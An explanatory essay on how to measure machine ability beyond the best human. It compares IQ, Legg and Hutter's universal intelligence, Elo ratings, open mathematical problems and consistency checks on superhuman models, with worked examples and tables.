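IQ can't measure far beyond the best human, although its formula can produce any number, because a score is defined by how rare it is among people. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the top person in 8 billion has an IQ of about 195, and an IQ of 300 would belong to about one person in $10^{40}$. No population that large has ever existed, so nobody could find out which questions that person would get right. Measuring further requires a unit that doesn't depend on how people rank against each other.

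### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure makes no reference to people at all. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. A person pressing buttons counts.
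- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

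The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favored simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next.

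Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale continues past human ability up to a perfect agent called AIXI, which considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. They don't know how high a person would score, and suggest that people might not do much better than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialized for handling signals from the human senses.

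They present the formula as a definition rather than a practical test. No computer can calculate $K$ for every environment, and AIXI can't be built either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) developed a prototype test and used it to compare artificial agents, but such a test can sample only a finite number of environments. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as a goal for AI because no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments.

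The weights also make the measure a poor guide to how far a machine is ahead on complicated tasks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, winning every game instead of losing every game adds at most $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, to the score. A machine could therefore be far better than people at running a hospital and score almost no higher for it. The test still isn't easy, because a short program can set a very hard problem.

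*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

A program that is short on one computer can be long on another. Suppose there are only two environments, a number puzzle and a maze. The first reference machine has built-in instructions for arithmetic, so the puzzle takes 1 bit to describe and the maze takes 3. The second has built-in instructions for drawing maps, so the puzzle takes 3 bits and the maze takes 1. A robot does well at the puzzle and badly in the maze, and a person does the opposite.

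| | Reward in the puzzle | Reward in the maze | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Person | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

On the first machine, the puzzle has a weight of $2^{-1}$ and the maze $2^{-3}$, so the robot scores

$$\tfrac12\times0.9+\tfrac18\times0.2=0.475$$

On the first machine, the robot is therefore more intelligent than the person, and on the second it is less intelligent, although neither the robot nor the person has changed.

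Legg and Hutter say that the choice of machine has little effect on $K$. A programmer can write a translator that lets one machine run the other's programs, so the two values of $K$ can differ by no more than the length of the translator. A few extra bits hardly matter for very long programs. But the formula uses $K$ as an exponent, so even a 10-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

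In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how serious this problem is. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. An agent that does what AIXI would do gets no reward from then on, and one that does anything else gets the maximum reward forever. They then choose weights that give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. AIXI, which had the highest possible score under the original weights, now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

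These choices are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural. The measure might rank most agents in much the same order with two sensible machines. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of computer, much as a human benchmark depends on an arbitrary choice of people.

A machine that beats people at every task on a list is ahead no matter how the tasks are weighted, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can be ahead in every computable environment. If two agents behave differently, there is some situation in which they choose different actions. Some environment leads to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and never rewards the second's. So for any superintelligence, there is an environment in which an ordinary person beats it. Anyone who calls a machine better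 than people at everything has to leave out such environments, which means choosing a range of tasks, as Chollet and Majumdar both argue.

### Elo ratings

Chess players' Elo ratings measure ability without anyone having to say how hard a position is. If player A has a rating of $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect to score 0.5 each, while a player who is 200 points ahead expects about 0.76 and one who is 400 ahead about 0.91. After each game, a player who did better than expected gains points and the other loses them.

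If the human record chess rating of 2882 and the best program's 2020 rating of 3558 were on the same scale, the 676-point gap would mean that the human could expect to score about 2 points in 100 games, for example by drawing four and losing the rest. Programs have improved since 2020, so the gap is probably larger now.

Ratings can exceed the best human's because machines can play each other. If one program beats every human, and a second scores 64 per cent against the first, the second is rated about 100 points higher. A third can then be rated 100 points above the second. Each step needs only two players close enough in strength for both to score sometimes, so ratings can keep rising well beyond the point where people lose every game.

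The chain has to start with games between people and programs, and there are few of these because everyone knows who will win. People mostly earn their ratings against other people, and programs against other programs. Predictions depend only on the gap between two players' ratings, so adding 300 points to every program's rating would leave the predictions for games between programs unchanged, but would raise the best program's apparent lead over the best person in 2020 from 676 points to 976. Organizers could connect the two groups better with handicap games, in which the program starts without a knight, say, and the person has a real chance, though they would then have to work out how many rating points a knight is worth.

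Draws make strong players look closer in strength than they are. Suppose two programs draw 90 games out of 100, and the better one wins eight and loses two. It scores 53 per cent, which puts it about 21 rating points ahead. With no draws and the same four-to-one ratio of wins to losses, it would be 241 points ahead. Ratings may also have a ceiling if perfect play at chess leads to a draw, as it does at noughts and crosses. Computer contests often start from unbalanced positions to produce more decisive games.

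A single number can also hide a specific weakness. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) cites research in which simple strategies designed to exploit a particular Go program beat programs far stronger than people. A rating based on ordinary games would not reveal this weakness.

Elo works best where the rules determine who has won. Websites have extended it to chatbots, and so to many more subjects, by asking users which of two answers they prefer. But this relies on users being able to tell which answer is better, and they may not be able to when both come from machines with more knowledge than they have.

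### Problems that nobody has solved

Open problems are an obvious place to look for superhuman ability, because a machine that solves one has done something no person had managed. But the difficulty of an open problem is unknown until someone solves it. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because it is extremely hard, or because few people have tried it.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians propose and an editorial board sorts into four tiers, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". A problem in the lowest tier must be at least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The tiers mainly describe how much mathematicians would care about a solution, rather than how hard it is to find.

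Each problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* comes with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a table of 668 rows and columns containing only 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is very hard, but a computer can quickly check all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited a solution to three people and Claude.

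Epoch AI doesn't give models percentage scores on the collection's 50 problems, because it retires each problem once someone has solved it. It also estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. The number that can be solved is therefore unknown, and a machine that had solved 35 might have solved all that anyone could.

Experts' judgements of a problem can change after it is solved. The first problem in the collection that AI solved was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed several times to prove it. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian had rated it "Moderately Interesting". AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026) credits GPT-5.4 Pro with the solution, guided by two people who had developed their methods on similar problems. About four months later, Epoch AI removed the problem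 because it judged it, in hindsight, not notable enough.

It can also be hard to say who solved a problem. Epoch AI first credited people with a result about the group $M_{23}$, although one of the mathematicians said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. In September 2026, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was essential but did not work alone.

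Most open problems require a general proof rather than an object that a simple program can check, as *OEIS Open* (2026) points out. Researchers can include these problems by stating them in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) contains 1,642 open conjectures in this form. A model that finds a correct argument can still fail such a test if it can't translate the argument into Lean. Testers also have to establish that a problem is still open. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) lists the status of 46 per cent of its problems as uncertain.

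The share of problems that models solve varies with the collection:

| Collection or release | Problems | Results |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 113, mostly unsolved | Most models below 10%; six new solutions |
| OpenAI's release of October 2026 | About 4,000 posed | 372 results, of which 63% are full solutions |

The first row comes from *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three of the six solutions. OpenAI announced the release in the second row in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and the figures come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The full solutions amount to about 6 per cent of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. They judge at least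 three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent, so a rate means little unless we know how the problems were chosen.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI systems as already "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". The speed and breadth of OpenAI's results support this, since no mathematician could produce hundreds of results across most areas of mathematics at three hours each. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence, because so many able people had tried and failed to prove it.

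But a list of open problems can't show how far ahead of people machines are. Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 problems and solve 900. The other 100 go on a list, and a machine solves 10 of them. People score zero on this list only because it leaves out the 900 they solved. A fairer comparison would fix the list in advance and count how many problems people and machines each solve over the following year. Epoch AI hopes its collection will serve as such a stable reference point, though the comparison will become harder as fewer mathematicians work without AI.

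The lists also leave out most kinds of work. *ASI-Bench* (2026) tests models on research projects with less and less human guidance about methods. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building it. The benchmark can show that a model needs less help than before. It is less suited to measuring discoveries that no scientist has made, because its tasks come from existing scientific sources and have reference results.

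### Answers that nobody can grade

When people can't tell whether a machine's answer is right, they can still check whether its answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even though nobody yet knows the result.

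Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Yet among 200,000 such positions, these changes shifted Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. Even a novice could recognize that something had gone wrong in one position from a master's game, where Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning but lowered its estimate to zero after playing its own recommended move.

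They also asked two OpenAI models to forecast events. The table gives the share of tests in which the models' answers conflicted strongly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the answers should satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sporting records and running totals don't go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
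| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are old, and current ones may do much better. The checks can still find errors in stronger systems, but fewer of them. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each evaluation, its failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search program designed to find inconsistencies then found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

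Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A forecaster who answered "50 per cent" to every yes-or-no question would satisfy Bayes' rule and the rules about opposites and rewording while knowing nothing about the future. Developers can also improve one kind of consistency without improving the others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong conflicts between opposites fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent.

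Later work measures different kinds of inconsistency in a common unit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats a model's probabilities as prices and calculates how much profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose, in a simplified version with fixed prices, that a model gives both an event and its opposite a 60 per cent chance. A gambler could sell the model a ticket on each for 60 pence and pay £1 on the winning ticket. The gambler collects £1.20, pays out £1 and keeps 20 pence whatever happens. The guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the model is, but a perfectly consistent model could still be a terrible forecaster.

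Comparing two models' answers can set a limit on how accurate they are. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely right. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30, so they make at least 30 mistakes between them and can't both be right more than 85 per cent of the time. If they agree on every question, the comparison sets no limit, because they could both be right or both be wrong throughout.

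*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) suggests giving people smaller things to check. A person who can't follow a long answer may still be able to confirm that a particular step is wrong once someone points it out. The method depends on mistakes having simple, local evidence. A faulty proof usually contains a specific false step, but a bad economic plan may have no single sentence that anyone could show to be wrong.

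### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Does it show distance above humans? | Does it cover many domains? | Can anyone run it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who succeed | No, it stops at the best person | Yes | Partly, with estimates for most of the world |
| Universal intelligence | In principle, but the distance depends on the reference machine | Yes, every computable environment | Only as a rough approximation |
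| Elo ratings | Yes, if enough games connect people and machines | No, each game needs its own rating | Yes |
| Open problems | No, because their difficulty is unknown | Mostly mathematics so far | Yes |
| Consistency checks | No, they only reveal errors | Yes, wherever answers have to fit together | Yes |

Of these measures, only Elo already gives a usable distance between a machine and the best human, and each rating covers only one kind of contest. A tester could rate machines separately at chess, Go and many other contests, but would have to choose weights to combine the ratings into one number. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure speed of learning, which, like Elo, has no ceiling at the best human. Combining learning speeds across tasks would also require choosing weights.

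A tester can avoid choosing weights by reporting each distance separately. More games could confirm or refute a claim such as "about 700 points above the best person at chess". There is no comparable unit for scientific judgement or running a company, where contests are slow, luck plays a large part and people disagree about who has won.
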